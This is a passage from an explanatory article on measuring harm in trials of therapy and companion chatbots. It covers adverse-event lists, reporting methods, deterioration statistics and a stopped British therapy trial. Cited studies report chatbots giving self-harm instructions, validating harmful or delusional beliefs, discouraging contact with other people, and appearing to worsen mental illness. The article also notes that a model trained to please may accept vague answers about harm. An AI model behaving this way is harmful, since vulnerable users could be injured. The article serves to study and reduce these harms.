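| Governance, privacy and structure | Weak data security, use of confidences for marketing, sudden shutdown | Mostly neither, though a shutdown can harm users |

The 22 types can give a team ideas but can't serve as a ready-made list. Some appear in two groups. The 32 articles were conceptual, so the number that mention a risk doesn't measure how often it occurs. Thirteen mentioned data security and nine mentioned severe or high-risk cases, but that doesn't show that privacy is the greater danger. Evidence from patients can help a team choose which events to count. For example, NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that researchers screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients and found cases in which using a chatbot seemed to have made an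 illness worse. Most of these cases involved delusions, and others possibly involved mania, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

Tests with simulated users show what a list of output failures can contain. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play six invented people, from a teenage boy to an elderly person, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it, in 960 conversations with companion products and general-purpose chatbots. A second model checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as giving instructions for self-harm, validating harmful beliefs, denying that the user is at risk, and displacing contact with other people, and for seven protective ones, such as offering a crisis line. The companion products averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, compared with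 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots.

The threshold changed the results a lot. GPT-5.5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in 48.3% of its conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 46.7%. When only conversations with five or more instances counted, the rates were between 10 and 23%. Neither threshold is wrong, but a company that could choose between them after seeing the results would be tempted to publish the lower figure.

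Liao and colleagues also asked six experts whether they agreed with the definitions. Only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", and the team revised its definitions in response. Researchers should do this check before a study starts, because if experts cannot agree on what an entry means, the people who apply it during the study will not agree either.

A list can also include the right failure but cover too little of the conversation. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, and every chatbot recommended outside help. All 17 would have passed if the only output failure on the list had been "does not refer the user to help". But the simulated user then refused the help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5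 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through an average of 9.94.

The Claude models rarely recommended outside help after the user refused it, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it, but almost never asked about safety once the user changed the subject. It is not obvious which of these behaviors is the failure, and Nepal and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A team that lists "gives up too soon" as a harm therefore has to choose a number of refusals and give its reasons.

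Other tests vary the user's condition. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports on a study that tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations, using 30 user profiles built around vulnerabilities such as depression and psychosis.

Simulated users cannot come to harm, so tests that use them measure only bad replies. Diel and colleagues found that researchers have barely studied how bad replies affect real people, who may act on them or ignore them. A list that included only bad replies would also miss any harm that builds up without one.

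If eight people in a trial get worse, a list of harms to users does not show the developer what to change. Some output failures are so dangerous that nobody should wait for a participant to act on one. Developers can test for these failures before anyone uses the product, and again whenever they change the model. If researchers keep dated lists of both output failures and harms to users, they can also check whether people who received bad replies were more likely to get worse afterwards.

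### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a three-month trial of a companion app for lonely adults, with a control group that gets the app after the trial. The company's list of harms to users might look like this. The thresholds are invented, and a real team would test them on a few people first.

| Event | Threshold | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse event | Death, danger to life, hospital care or lasting disability, from any cause | Independent doctor |
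| Self-harm or suicidal thoughts | Any self-harm, or a step up from no thoughts to a wish to be dead, to thoughts of suicide, or to intent | Clinician, after an interview |
| Deterioration in depression | A rise of 5 points or more on a 27-point questionnaire | Scores |
| Delusions or mania | A new false belief held against clear evidence, or four days of unusually high mood with little sleep | Clinician, after an interview |
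| Stopping treatment | Gives up prescribed medicine or therapy without consulting a clinician | Participant's report |
| Withdrawal from people | Sees friends and family half as often as at the start, or less, for a month | Participant's report |
| Lost sleep | At least an hour less per night than at the start, on average over two weeks | Sleep diary |
| Heavy use | More than two hours a day with any chatbot, on average over two weeks | App records and participant's estimate |
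| Strong attachment | Would rather turn to a chatbot than to any person when upset, at two monthly checks in a row | Participant's report |
| Distress at losing the app | Upset for more than three days after an outage, an update or the end of access | Participant's report |

Heavy use and strong attachment go under the second heading, for effects that researchers record without judging whether they are harmful. Both entries refer to any chatbot because people in the control group may be using ChatGPT. Only the last event cannot happen in the control group during the trial, so the researchers should report it separately and leave it out of the comparison.

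Suppose Maria joins the trial after her husband leaves. By the sixth week, she talks to the app for three hours every evening and tells it that it is her best friend. Her depression score has improved by two points, but she now sees her sister once a month instead of every week. Judged only by the app's records and her depression score, she is a success. With this list, the researchers would record heavy use, withdrawal from people and perhaps strong attachment. They would not know whether the app had caused her withdrawal, but they could compare how often withdrawal occurred in the two groups.

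The team also has to decide when to act on an event, and that threshold may differ from the one for recording it. Someone who reports an intention to kill herself needs a call from a clinician the same day, while someone who sleeps an hour less probably does not.

For output failures, the team could take five or six entries from Liao and Nepal. A single reply that gives a method of suicide or advises someone to stop taking medicine would count. Discouraging the user from seeing other people might count only from the second time in a week, because one clumsy remark matters less than repeated ones. Two people who did not build the app would read the suspect replies and settle disagreements by a rule written in advance.

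Duggan and colleagues warn against trying to list every possible harm, because therapy can affect so many parts of a person's life that a complete list would be difficult to monitor and interpret. Large trials are already expensive to run, and participants who face sixty questions a week may stop answering them. Long lists also produce false alarms. If a team compares 40 unrelated events between two groups and treats a result as meaningful when chance would produce it one time in 20, it should expect about two such differences even if the app has no effect. With ten events, it should expect one such difference in every two trials.

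Duggan and colleagues recommend a short, flexible list that draws on the researchers' expertise and the patients' needs. A team can shorten its list by dropping any event it would do nothing about, even if the event turned out to be twice as common among app users. An open question about anything else that has gone badly will pick up some of what the list leaves out.

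## Asking users about harm instead of waiting for complaints

Researchers will learn of several events on the companion-app list, such as lost sleep or seeing less of friends, only if participants report them. They can wait for participants to mention these events (passive collection) or ask everyone set questions at scheduled times (active collection). Passive collection costs less but misses most events.

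### What people mention unprompted

In *Principles for defining adverse events in behavioral intervention research*, Horigian, Robbins and colleagues (2010) describe how they recorded harm in the trial of family therapy for teenagers who used drugs. According to Duggan and colleagues, participants spontaneously mentioned only 30% of adverse incidents to research assistants. The share rose to 70% when staff used structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same questions.

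That could mean either that the interviews brought the total to 70% or that they uncovered the 70% nobody had mentioned. The first reading is more natural. On that reading, the other 30% may have come from police and school records, since the teenagers' most common adverse events were arrest and suspension or dropping out of school. On either reading, researchers who waited for complaints would have missed about 70% of the known incidents. There may have been others that no method found.

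Drug research has produced similar results. In *Comparison of increasingly detailed elicitation methods for the assessment of adverse events* (2004), clinicians questioned young psychiatric outpatients and their parents in three stages. A general question brought up 48 adverse events, about a quarter of the eventual total. Questions about the patient's particular drug added 16, and a review of each body system added another 129. Many of the later additions were minor, but 19 of the 36 events that mattered clinically emerged only in the final stage. That stage took about 15 minutes, which was acceptable to the parents but not to the clinicians.

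*Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies that compared ways of asking about harm, mostly open questions against checklists. Where a ratio could be calculated, the share of people who reported at least one event was 12% to 64% as large with an open question as with a checklist. Six studies suggested that an open question tends to bring out the more severe or bothersome events, but in two others, some quite severe events came out only in an interview. It makes sense to start with an open question, so that the checklist doesn't shape the answer, and then go through the checklist.

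An open question put to every participant falls somewhere between active and passive collection. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues class the answers as spontaneous reports, which is reasonable because participants still decide what to mention. Participants in the Limbic Care trial received an open question each week, so a checklist would probably have produced more reports.

### Why therapists and grateful users miss harm

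Therapists may also miss problems that participants don't volunteer. They often say that they know when a client is getting worse, but *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), by Hannan and colleagues, gives reason to doubt it. According to the psychologist Tony Rousmaniere, 20 experienced therapists and 20 trainees predicted how their current clients would fare. They predicted that three of 550 clients would get worse, and 40 did. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy adds that the trainees identified one of the 40 and the experienced therapists identified none, even though the researchers had asked them which clients would be among the 8% who deteriorate.

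Hannan and colleagues also used a computer to compare clients' questionnaire scores with their expected progress. By the third session, this method had identified 85% of the clients who deteriorated, and by the end of treatment it had identified all of them. The 100% figure means little because the same scores determined who had deteriorated. The 85% figure is more useful, though a clinic would also want to know how many false alarms the method produced.

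*Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) tested whether therapists notice deterioration, which is easier than predicting it. Clients at an American university's counselling centre filled in a symptom questionnaire before each session. The team found 70 sessions at which a client scored at least 14 points worse than when they started, the smallest reliable change on that scale. They then read the therapists' notes from those sessions. Fifteen of the notes (21%) recorded that the client was worse, 41 did not mention progress, and two recorded an improvement.

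The team then looked at 41 cases that should have been obvious because the score had worsened by 30 points or more since the previous session. The case notes recorded the worsening in 13 of them (32%). Some therapists may have noticed it and not written it down, and a few notes included the score without comment. But a researcher who relies on case notes to find harm would still miss those cases.

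Duggan and colleagues cite research showing that patients tend to hide negative reactions and that even experienced therapists rarely detect this. A chatbot has only the user's words to go on, so it may do no better.

People can be grateful for a treatment that harms them, as the counselled boys in the Cambridge-Somerville study were. According to Duggan and colleagues, the boys who did worst had received the most help and had the most cooperative parents. Researchers have suggested that the counselling raised the boys' hopes and then disappointed them when it stopped, or that they learned bad behaviour from each other at summer camp, but nobody has established the cause.

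Asking directly about harm at the end of the counselling would not have been enough either, because the early deaths and much of the alcoholism came later. Researchers could detect those only by following both groups for decades.

### Questionnaires on negative effects

A team can take some of its questions from existing instruments. In *Assessing the unwanted*, Herzog, Lauff and colleagues found nine instruments for recording the negative effects of psychotherapy. Together these covered 17 kinds of effect, but there was no agreement on which effects matter most. The evidence that the instruments measure these effects well was usually unsatisfactory. Three of the best known work as follows.

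| Instrument | Who answers | What it covers | How it handles cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ) | Patient | Unwanted experiences such as new symptoms, hopelessness, stigma and dependence on the treatment, and how badly each affected the patient | Patient chooses between the treatment and other circumstances |
| Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP) | Patient | Changes for the worse in personal life, relationships and work, and misconduct by the therapist | Patient says whether the therapy was responsible |
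| UE-ATR checklist (short for unwanted events and adverse treatment reactions) | Therapist | Unwanted events, their severity and how long they lasted | Therapist judges whether the therapy caused the event, and whether the therapy was properly delivered |

In *Systematische Erfassung von Nebenwirkungen ambulanter Verhaltenstherapie*, Schermuly-Haupt (2020) used the UE-ATR checklist to interview 100 trainee therapists about 100 of their cases, and found side effects of correctly delivered therapy in 43 cases. Most of these effects lasted hours or days. Schermuly-Haupt argues that patients can describe what went wrong but struggle to say why, while therapists know how these disorders usually develop.

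Therapists have a stake in the answer, though the point about patients is fair. The same trainees expected side effects in about half of all therapies but were more optimistic about their own work. Given Hannan's and Hatfield's results, using the checklist without also asking the patient would be unwise.

Questions about cause are an even bigger problem with chatbots. A man who believes a chatbot has revealed his secret mission will not report a delusion or blame the chatbot for it. A woman who has stopped seeing her friends may think they let her down. Researchers should therefore first ask everyone in the trial the same questions about what has happened, then ask separately about the cause. They can then compare the groups using every event, whatever participants think caused it.

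All three instruments also predate generative chatbots and were designed for a course of treatment. Many users of a companion product would not say they were in treatment, so questions about "the therapy" would confuse them. A team would have to reword these questions and add others about sleep, time with other people, beliefs the chatbot has encouraged, and distress when the product changes or disappears. It should also ask how people are coping with daily life. The patients interviewed for *Deterioration in mental health* described an overwhelming sense of depletion and a loss of everyday functioning, neither of which a symptom score fully captures.

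Some trials already combine several methods. In *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder*, therapists see participants every week and can note adverse events, and participants fill in symptom questionnaires during treatment and the NEQ at the end. A questionnaire at the end would, on its own, rely on participants remembering a bad fortnight from two months earlier.

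### How trial patients choose to report

People are more likely to report harm when reporting takes little effort. In *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting*, Lukka, Vesterinen and colleagues (2025) studied 1,001 Finnish adults with depression in a 12-week trial of a game meant to relieve their symptoms. Participants could report an adverse event in four ways.

| Method | How it worked | Participants who used it to report an adverse event |
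|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the game | An open question after each of 28 levels | 113 (11.3%) |
| Email | Participant writes to the study staff | 41 (4.1%) |
| Support form | Participant finds it in the main menu | 11 (1.1%) |
| Telephone | Participant calls during office hours | 4 (0.4%) |

In total, 148 people (14.8%) reported at least one event. If the researchers had offered only a telephone number, as many products do for complaints, they might have heard from very few of these people. Some would presumably have phoned if they had no easier option, so the figures do not show exactly how many reports each method would produce alone.

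The prompt in the game wasn't enough either, since 35 of the 148, nearly a quarter, reported only by other means. The game also advised participants to stop playing if they had an adverse event, and anyone who did would finish no more levels and so see no more prompts. Even people who kept playing saw the prompt less often as the levels got longer.

The prompt invited general feedback as well as reports of harm. Allen's review suggests that a short checklist might have found more. Lukka and colleagues mention another study, of a self-help app for people with depressive symptoms, in which 22.7% reported adverse events on a standard questionnaire. The products and users differed, so the wording of the questions may explain only part of the gap.

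### Choices for an AI product

The chatbot should not be the only means of asking users about harm. A user who is fond of a companion may not want to hurt its feelings, and one who fears losing access may say that all is well. A model trained to please might also accept a vague answer without following up. The regular questions can appear in the app on a plain form outside the conversation, with a notice saying who will read the answers and that they won't affect access.

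Someone outside the product team should interview people whose answers suggest serious harm, along with a random sample of the rest. In *Negative effects in psychotherapy*, Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues (2018) warn that patients may keep quiet about harm with a researcher who is also studying the benefits. Ideally, the interviewer doesn't know who has been using the app.

Interviewers also need training. *Monitoring adverse social and medical events in public health trials* describes a trial of home visits in which the number of events recorded varied too much between sites, perhaps because research nurses had to interpret too much for themselves. The team responded with more training. *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis* (Eisner, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 sets of procedures for recording adverse events and found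 large gaps in staff training and supervision. Eisner and colleagues have published a template, based on the EMPOWER trial's procedures, that other teams can adapt.

People forget events when the questions are too far apart, but daily questions can tire them or, as in the EMPOWER trial, make them brood. A reasonable schedule for the three-month companion trial would be one or two questions a week, a full checklist each month and an interview at the end. The team should also ask everything once before the trial begins, to find out how often these events already happen.

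Users should still be asked about harm after their access ends, when grief over losing a companion would appear. According to Eisner and colleagues, some studies keep recording adverse events for a set period afterwards, such as 30 days. Among the exercise trials covered by *Invisible Harms, Visible Benefits?*, only one looked for adverse events after the programme had finished.

Taher and colleagues report that a temporary worsening can be an adverse reaction if it makes someone drop out. In *Adverse or therapeutic*, a study of a mindfulness-based therapy for people with bipolar disorder, the researchers did not approach people who had dropped out, and they acknowledged that serious adverse events may have been more common in that group.

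Suppose 500 people start using an app and 100 of them quit. Among the 400 who stay, 20 report harm, so the team publishes a rate of 5%. If 20 of the 100 who quit were also harmed, the true rate is 8%.

The trial team should collect each participant's email address, telephone number and permission to use them at the start. When a participant deletes the app or stops opening it, a team member should contact them within a week or two. The 2026 trial *Transdiagnostic metacognitive therapy compared to disorder-specific cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders* will ask patients who stop early for their reasons and invite them to complete the final assessment. People who leave an app trial should also get the checklist, because "I lost interest" can be a polite way to avoid giving the real reason.

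Relatives should be able to report harms too, because some of the worst harms prevent the user from reporting them. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever, and a participant who has died by suicide cannot report anything. Maria, the invented patient, might tell the researchers that she sees her family as much as she wants, while her sister knows that the visits have almost stopped.

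Rozental and colleagues discuss interviewing relatives but note that patients would have to consent. Participants could agree at the start to let the team and one named person contact each other, without giving that person access to any conversations. Relatives' own interests may also affect what they report. A husband may say his wife is getting worse because she has started standing up to him, which she considers progress, so staff should record his account separately from hers.

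### A false difference between groups

Interviewing only one group about harm can make a trial's comparison misleading. Suppose the app has no effect on harm, and 10% of people in both the app and control groups are harmed. Suppose also that interviews find 70% of these cases and waiting for complaints finds 30%, as in the more natural reading of Horigian's figures. If the team interviews only the app group, it will record harm in 7% of app users and 3% of controls. Interviewing only the control group would reverse those figures.

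| How the team collects reports | Recorded in app group | Recorded in control group | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews both groups | 7% | 7% | No difference |
| Waits for complaints in both | 3% | 3% | No difference, but most harm missed |
| Interviews only the app group | 7% | 3% | App looks more than twice as harmful |
| Interviews only the control group | 3% | 7% | App looks protective |

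The last two results are examples of unequal detection, which a larger trial would not fix. With 1,000 people in each group, the team would record 70 cases against 30, a gap that chance would almost never produce. With 10,000 in each group, the false result would look even more certain.

Something like this may have happened in the family-therapy trial. Horigian and colleagues recorded adverse events in 6.1% of family members in the family-therapy group and 2.8% of those in the usual-treatment group. They think a probable explanation is that family members in the first group attended therapy sessions, where staff had more chances to hear about their problems. A real risk from the therapy would have produced the same figures, so nobody can now tell which explanation is correct.

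A new trial can easily repeat this fault. In *Feasibility of an adjunctive INtervention for Debilitating symptom complexes attributed to ticks*, a trial planned in 2026, therapists will review adverse events at every session with the people assigned to therapy. People on a waiting list have no sessions, so in any trial of this kind somebody else has to question them just as often. In an app trial, the usual mistake would be to show prompts in the app and give the control group only an email address. Everyone should get the same questions on the same dates by the same route, and staff should separately count anything they learn only from the app.

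It is worth asking the control group about harm too, because a high rate of adverse events among people offered a product may be no higher than the rate in the control group. In *The Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of a Universal Digital Parenting Intervention*, 48.4% of the parents offered an app had an adverse event, compared with 57.7% of the control group.

### Whether asking creates complaints

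Some therapists and developers object that a list of possible harms makes people suspect problems they would not otherwise have considered. A user who has never thought of herself as dependent on a chatbot may begin to wonder when a form asks about it every month. Rozental and colleagues similarly think that too much emphasis on risk could weaken patients' expectation of getting better, although nobody has yet shown that telling patients about the risks harms them.

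Active collection brings in reports that have little to do with the treatment. *Adverse or therapeutic* used interviews with patients who had reported adverse events and found that the mindfulness therapy had not caused some of them. It also cites a study of mindfulness training for teachers and students in which 67% of participants reported unpleasant experiences, but only 2 to 7% had experiences considered harmful.

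These are good reasons to ask how severe an event was and how long it lasted. They are weak reasons to avoid asking about harm altogether, because a control group asked the same questions should report about as many spurious complaints. It also helps to ask before treatment begins. In *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme*, about 9% of families reported an adverse event in the four weeks before the programme started, and 10% did after the first session. Without the earlier figure, the 10% might have looked like an effect of the programme.

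Regular questions may also prevent harm. Rozental and colleagues cite research in which 23.2% of patients deteriorated without monitoring, compared with 15.2% when therapists received patients' scores between sessions and 8.5% when therapists also had tools for working out what was going wrong. The lower rates suggest that asking doesn't mainly make people feel worse.

The starting rate of 23.2% is far above the 5 to 10% usually quoted for psychotherapy, so these patients were probably already doing badly, and the benefit for others may be smaller. Michael Lambert has run several studies of this kind and co-wrote the commentary, so researcher allegiance may be a source of bias. Rozental and colleagues themselves want larger studies that measure outcomes with a different questionnaire from the one therapists see. They also note that monitoring symptom scores misses other kinds of adverse events.

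The monitoring worked by warning a therapist, who could then change the treatment. An AI company that collects weekly scores but doesn't act on them should not expect fewer users to get worse.

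## Measuring deterioration and rare events against a comparison group

Anyone acting on a user's weekly score must first decide how large a rise counts as deterioration. People's answers vary from week to week even when their condition doesn't, so a rise of a point or two on a depression questionnaire is weak evidence that someone is worse. The usual tool is the reliable change index, which the psychologists Jacobson and Truax published in 1991. It compares a person's change with the change that measurement error alone could produce.

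### How large a rise has to be

The index treats each score as the person's true level plus a random error. A scale's reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people, so a reliability of 0.84 leaves 16% to error. If SD is the standard deviation of scores at the start, their variance is SD², and the part due to error is SD² × (1 − r). A change in score contains two errors, one from each questionnaire, and their variances add up to 2 × SD² × (1 − r). The square root of that sum is the typical size of a change due to error alone. The index divides the person's change by it:

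change in score ÷ (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, with an SD of 5.5 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 5.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.84)), or 3.11 points. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, 95% of these differences fall within 1.96 standard errors when a person's true score hasn't changed. Researchers therefore call a change reliable when the reliable change index (the change divided by its standard error) exceeds 1.96, which here means a rise of more than about 6.1 points. Since scores are whole numbers, a person's score has to worsen by at least seven points.

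Maria, the invented patient, went from 14 to 20 in the eighth week of therapy. Her index is 1.93, below the 1.96 cutoff, so she would not count as having deteriorated. But the index depends on how much scores vary among the trial's participants. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, report an SD of 5.4 on a scale of this kind. With that SD, Maria's index would be just above 1.96, and she would count.

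The reliability figure matters even more. With an SD of 5.5, a reliability of 0.93 would lower the threshold to 4.0 points, and one of 0.75 would raise it to 7.6. Reliability can also be measured in different ways. Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring (2019), in *In the Absence of Effects*, used test-retest reliability, which measures how closely people's scores agree when they fill in the same questionnaire twice. In one of their trials, the threshold came to 10.13 points on an anxiety scale. The alternative, internal consistency, measures how well the questions agree with each other on one occasion, so it misses day-to-day variation. A team should publish its threshold in points, along with the SD and reliability behind it, because "reliable deterioration" can mean four points in one trial and eight in another.

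Even if nobody's condition changed, up to 2.5% of people would cross the threshold for deterioration by chance, which is a large share of a rate of around 6%. The index also can't detect deterioration near the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 21 out of 27 can rise by at most six points, which is too few to count as deterioration however much worse she gets. For the most depressed participants, a team has to rely on recorded events such as self-harm and hospital care.

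### Whether 6% or 19% of young patients got worse

*The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021) combined 40 randomised trials with 3,779 participants. It estimated that 6% of the young people in therapy deteriorated, compared with 13% in the control groups.

Cuijpers and colleagues had to estimate how many patients deteriorated, because most of the trials had published only average scores and their spread. They assumed that scores followed a bell curve and that every scale had a reliability of 0.75, then calculated the share of patients beyond the reliable-change threshold. In earlier work, rates estimated this way agreed closely with published ones (a correlation of 0.94), but that check covered only response and remission. Deterioration is harder to estimate because it lies at the far end of the curve, where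 a departure from the bell shape affects the estimate most.

The abstract also says that 5.1 young people would need to receive therapy to prevent one from deteriorating, but the difference of seven percentage points between the rates means the number should be about 14.

McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, objected that the index shows only whether a change is probably different from zero. Many people truly get worse by less than the threshold, and the index leaves them unclassified, along with those who improve slightly. In these trials, 40% of the treated group and 55% of the controls were unclassified.

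McAleavey worked backwards from the published percentages. Cuijpers and colleagues had also reported that 54% of treated patients reliably improved. Only one bell curve has 54% of its area below −1.96 and 6% above +1.96, in units of the typical measurement error. Its mean is −2.23 (an improvement) and its SD is 2.70. Measurement error, which has an SD of 1 in these units, accounts for part of that spread. Removing it leaves √(2.70² − 1²), or 2.50, as the SD of true changes. On this narrower curve, 19% of the area lies above zero, the side that represents worsening. The same calculation for the control groups gives 36%.

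The 6% is the estimated share whose scores rose by more than error would normally explain, while the 19% is the estimated share who truly got worse by any amount, even half a point. McAleavey defends the broader count by arguing that no patient should become more depressed during treatment. But on McAleavey's curve, only about 5% of treated patients truly worsened by more than the threshold, compared with 11% of controls. Most of the 19% had smaller rises, some of which would have been too small for anyone to notice.

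The curve may also be too wide. With a reliability of 0.75, its spread of 2.70 units is about 1.9 times the SD of the starting scores. If final scores varied as much as starting scores and were unrelated to them, the spread of changes would be only 1.4 times that SD. Real patients' starting and final scores are related, which should make the spread smaller still. McAleavey fitted a single curve to figures pooled from trials with different results, which may have stretched it. McAleavey argues that both sets of figures deserve equal confidence because the new ones use only published results, but the 19% needs an extra assumption and is less secure.

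Treated patients did better than controls by either method. The dispute matters most to someone who wants to tell a patient her chance of getting worse. Researchers with individual scores can avoid much of it by publishing how many people in each group had scores that rose by one point, two points and so on.

### Why a rate needs a comparison group

Karyotaki and colleagues analysed individual participants' scores from 13 trials with 3,805 adults. The trials tested cognitive behavioural therapy that people worked through online without a therapist's help, one of the closer precedents for a therapy chatbot. By the reliable change index, 5.8% of the treated group, or about one in 17, deteriorated within 6 to 16 weeks.

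In the control groups, however, 9.1% deteriorated. The odds of deterioration were 0.62 times as high with the program as without it (margin of error 0.46 to 0.83). Karyotaki and colleagues found a similar result when they counted any rise of at least one point, which occurred in 26.2% of the treated group and 35.3% of the controls. Linardon's 6.7% deterioration rate among users of mental-health apps is likewise hard to interpret without the control groups' rate.

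A treatment can harm some people even if fewer people get worse with it than without it. Suppose that 91 of 1,000 people would get worse without treatment. If treatment prevents 50 of those cases and causes 17 new ones, 58 people get worse, which matches the 5.8% that Karyotaki and colleagues found. The trial shows only the net effect, so nobody can tell which 17 people were harmed. Researchers can look for types of people who do worse with the treatment, but Karyotaki and colleagues found none when they checked age, sex, education, starting severity and several other characteristics.

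The contrast is even larger in trials for post-traumatic stress disorder. Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina (2022), in *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder*, looked at both passive control groups, such as waiting lists, and active ones, such as usual care.

| Comparison | Deteriorated in therapy | Deteriorated in control group | Risk ratio (margin of error) |
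|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy and passive control | Under 1% | About 11% | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.28) |
| Therapy and active control | About 0.5% | About 5% | 0.36 (0.14 to 0.92) |

These figures are reassuring for the many therapists who fear that making patients revisit a trauma will harm them. But only 56 of the 157 eligible trials reported on harms. The true rates could be higher if the other 101 teams were less careful or had worse results.

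How often a team measures deterioration can also greatly change the rate. Nearly all the trials compared scores before and after treatment. One trial of group therapy for military personnel checked after every session, and found so much more deterioration that Hoppen and colleagues treated the trial as an outlier. Its researchers attributed 73% of the cases in the trauma-focused group to the treatment, but at follow-up each group had only one case. Frequent measurement finds people like Maria, who was worse in the eighth week and better by the sixteenth, but it also makes it more likely that somebody will cross the threshold by chance. A team can limit these false alarms by requiring two high scores in a row, and it must measure both groups equally often.

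The control groups in the table also differ, with about 11% of people deteriorating in passive groups and 5% in active ones. The trials differed in other ways, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. But waiting may itself be bad for some people. They have asked for help and not received it, and they may put off looking elsewhere because they expect treatment soon.

A waiting list can therefore make a harmful product look safe. Suppose that over three months 5% of lonely adults would get worse if offered nothing, 9% get worse on a waiting list, and 7% get worse using a companion app. The app seems protective compared with the waiting list, but more of its users get worse than if they had been offered nothing. A comparison with usual care can mislead in the same way. The final report of the British personality-disorder trial discussed below cites a suggestion that ordinary psychiatric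 care used to harm some of these patients, so that specialist treatments looked good mainly because they did less harm.

A chatbot trial can avoid much of this problem by using ChatGPT and an assessment-only group as controls, as Kuta and colleagues did, as long as nobody in the assessment-only group is waiting for treatment.

### People who leave before the last questionnaire

A comparison can still mislead if people who feel worse stop answering. In Karyotaki's trials, 28.4% of the treated group left without giving a final score, compared with 22% of the controls. People on a waiting list have a reason to stay because they still expect treatment.

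Karyotaki and colleagues filled in missing scores using multiple imputation, which estimates each score from those of similar people who stayed and adds random variation. They repeated this 100 times so that the final margin of error would reflect the uncertainty about the missing scores. The method assumes that people who left did about as well as similar people who stayed. The researchers acknowledge that if people left because they were getting worse, and nothing in the data shows it, the estimate of deterioration will be too low.

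They also analysed only the people who gave a final score and found almost the same rates as before, 6.1% with the program and 9.1% without. They took this as a sign that the result was robust, but it is weak support because that analysis leaves out the people who left and can't show whether they were worse off than the others.

A more useful check is to calculate how many of the people who left the treated group would have to have deteriorated to change the conclusion. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis, and the published figures allow a rough one. Of the 2,220 people in the treated group, 1,590 gave a final score, and about 97 of them had deteriorated. The group's rate would match the controls' 9.1% if 105 of the 630 who left (about 17%) had also deteriorated, for a total of 202. That 17% is nearly three times the rate among those who stayed. This assumes that controls who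 left did no worse than controls who stayed. A rate of 17% is possible but would be surprising, so the program probably doesn't increase deterioration overall.

The most extreme assumptions are less helpful because, with this many missing scores, they can support opposite conclusions. If everyone who left the treated group had deteriorated and nobody who left the control group had, the deterioration rates would be 33% in the treated group and 7% in the control group. The opposite assumption gives 4% and 29%.

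Assumptions that are cautious about benefit may not be cautious about harm. In their main analysis, Cuijpers and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as a non-responder, which gave a response rate of 39%. Counting them all as responders would have given 47%. Their rule guards against exaggerating how well therapy works, but it would not reveal people who left because they had got worse, since "non-responder" means only that someone did not improve.

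A team running an app trial can do several things to reduce the problem:

- Analyse everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who never opened the app.
- Add a short depression questionnaire to the checklist for people who leave.
- Use weekly scores to check whether people were getting worse just before they left, and compare this between the groups.
- Publish the number missing from each group and the tipping point.

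### The trial that stopped recruiting

The British trial that prompted Duggan and colleagues to study adverse events had a control group, an independent monitoring committee and a long follow-up, but its researchers still could not establish whether the treatment had caused harm. *Psychoeducation with problem-solving (PEPS) therapy for adults with personality disorder* (McMurran, Crawford and colleagues, 2016) gives the full history.

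PEPS began with up to four individual sessions in which people learned about their personality disorder, followed by 12 group sessions on solving problems with other people. Researchers assigned 154 people to PEPS plus usual treatment and 152 to usual treatment alone, and planned to follow them for 72 weeks. The researchers counted deaths, hospital stays and other serious, unexpected events.

Only the monitoring committee routinely saw the results separately for each group. On 29 October 2012, its chair warned the steering committee, which oversaw the trial, about a pattern of serious events. The monitoring committee wanted to suspend recruitment and investigate, but let people already in treatment continue because stopping could also harm them. On 6 November, the steering committee instead ordered the researchers to stop recruiting and end the trial therapy, but to keep collecting data.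 It also told them to consider how to tell participants about the possible harm. The researchers challenged the decision, and the steering committee unanimously upheld it on 19 November.

Nineteen people were in treatment at the time. The team found no earlier example to follow, and Duggan and colleagues believe that no British trial of a psychological therapy had ever stopped recruiting because of adverse events. Staff had to work out how to end therapy safely for people who often react badly to losing support. McMurran and colleagues recommend planning for this in advance, and companion-app trials need such a plan too.

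During the trial, 60 people in the PEPS group (39%) had at least one adverse event, compared with 39 in the control group (26%). The PEPS group had 117 events and the control group 76. Of the 41 extra events, 26 were related to mental health, including 15 cases of self-harm or overdose. Four people died, all in the PEPS group, two of them by suicide. McMurran and colleagues thought the deaths seemed unrelated to the therapy, but suspected a link in one non-fatal overdose, which the person took partly out of anxiety about the coming group sessions.

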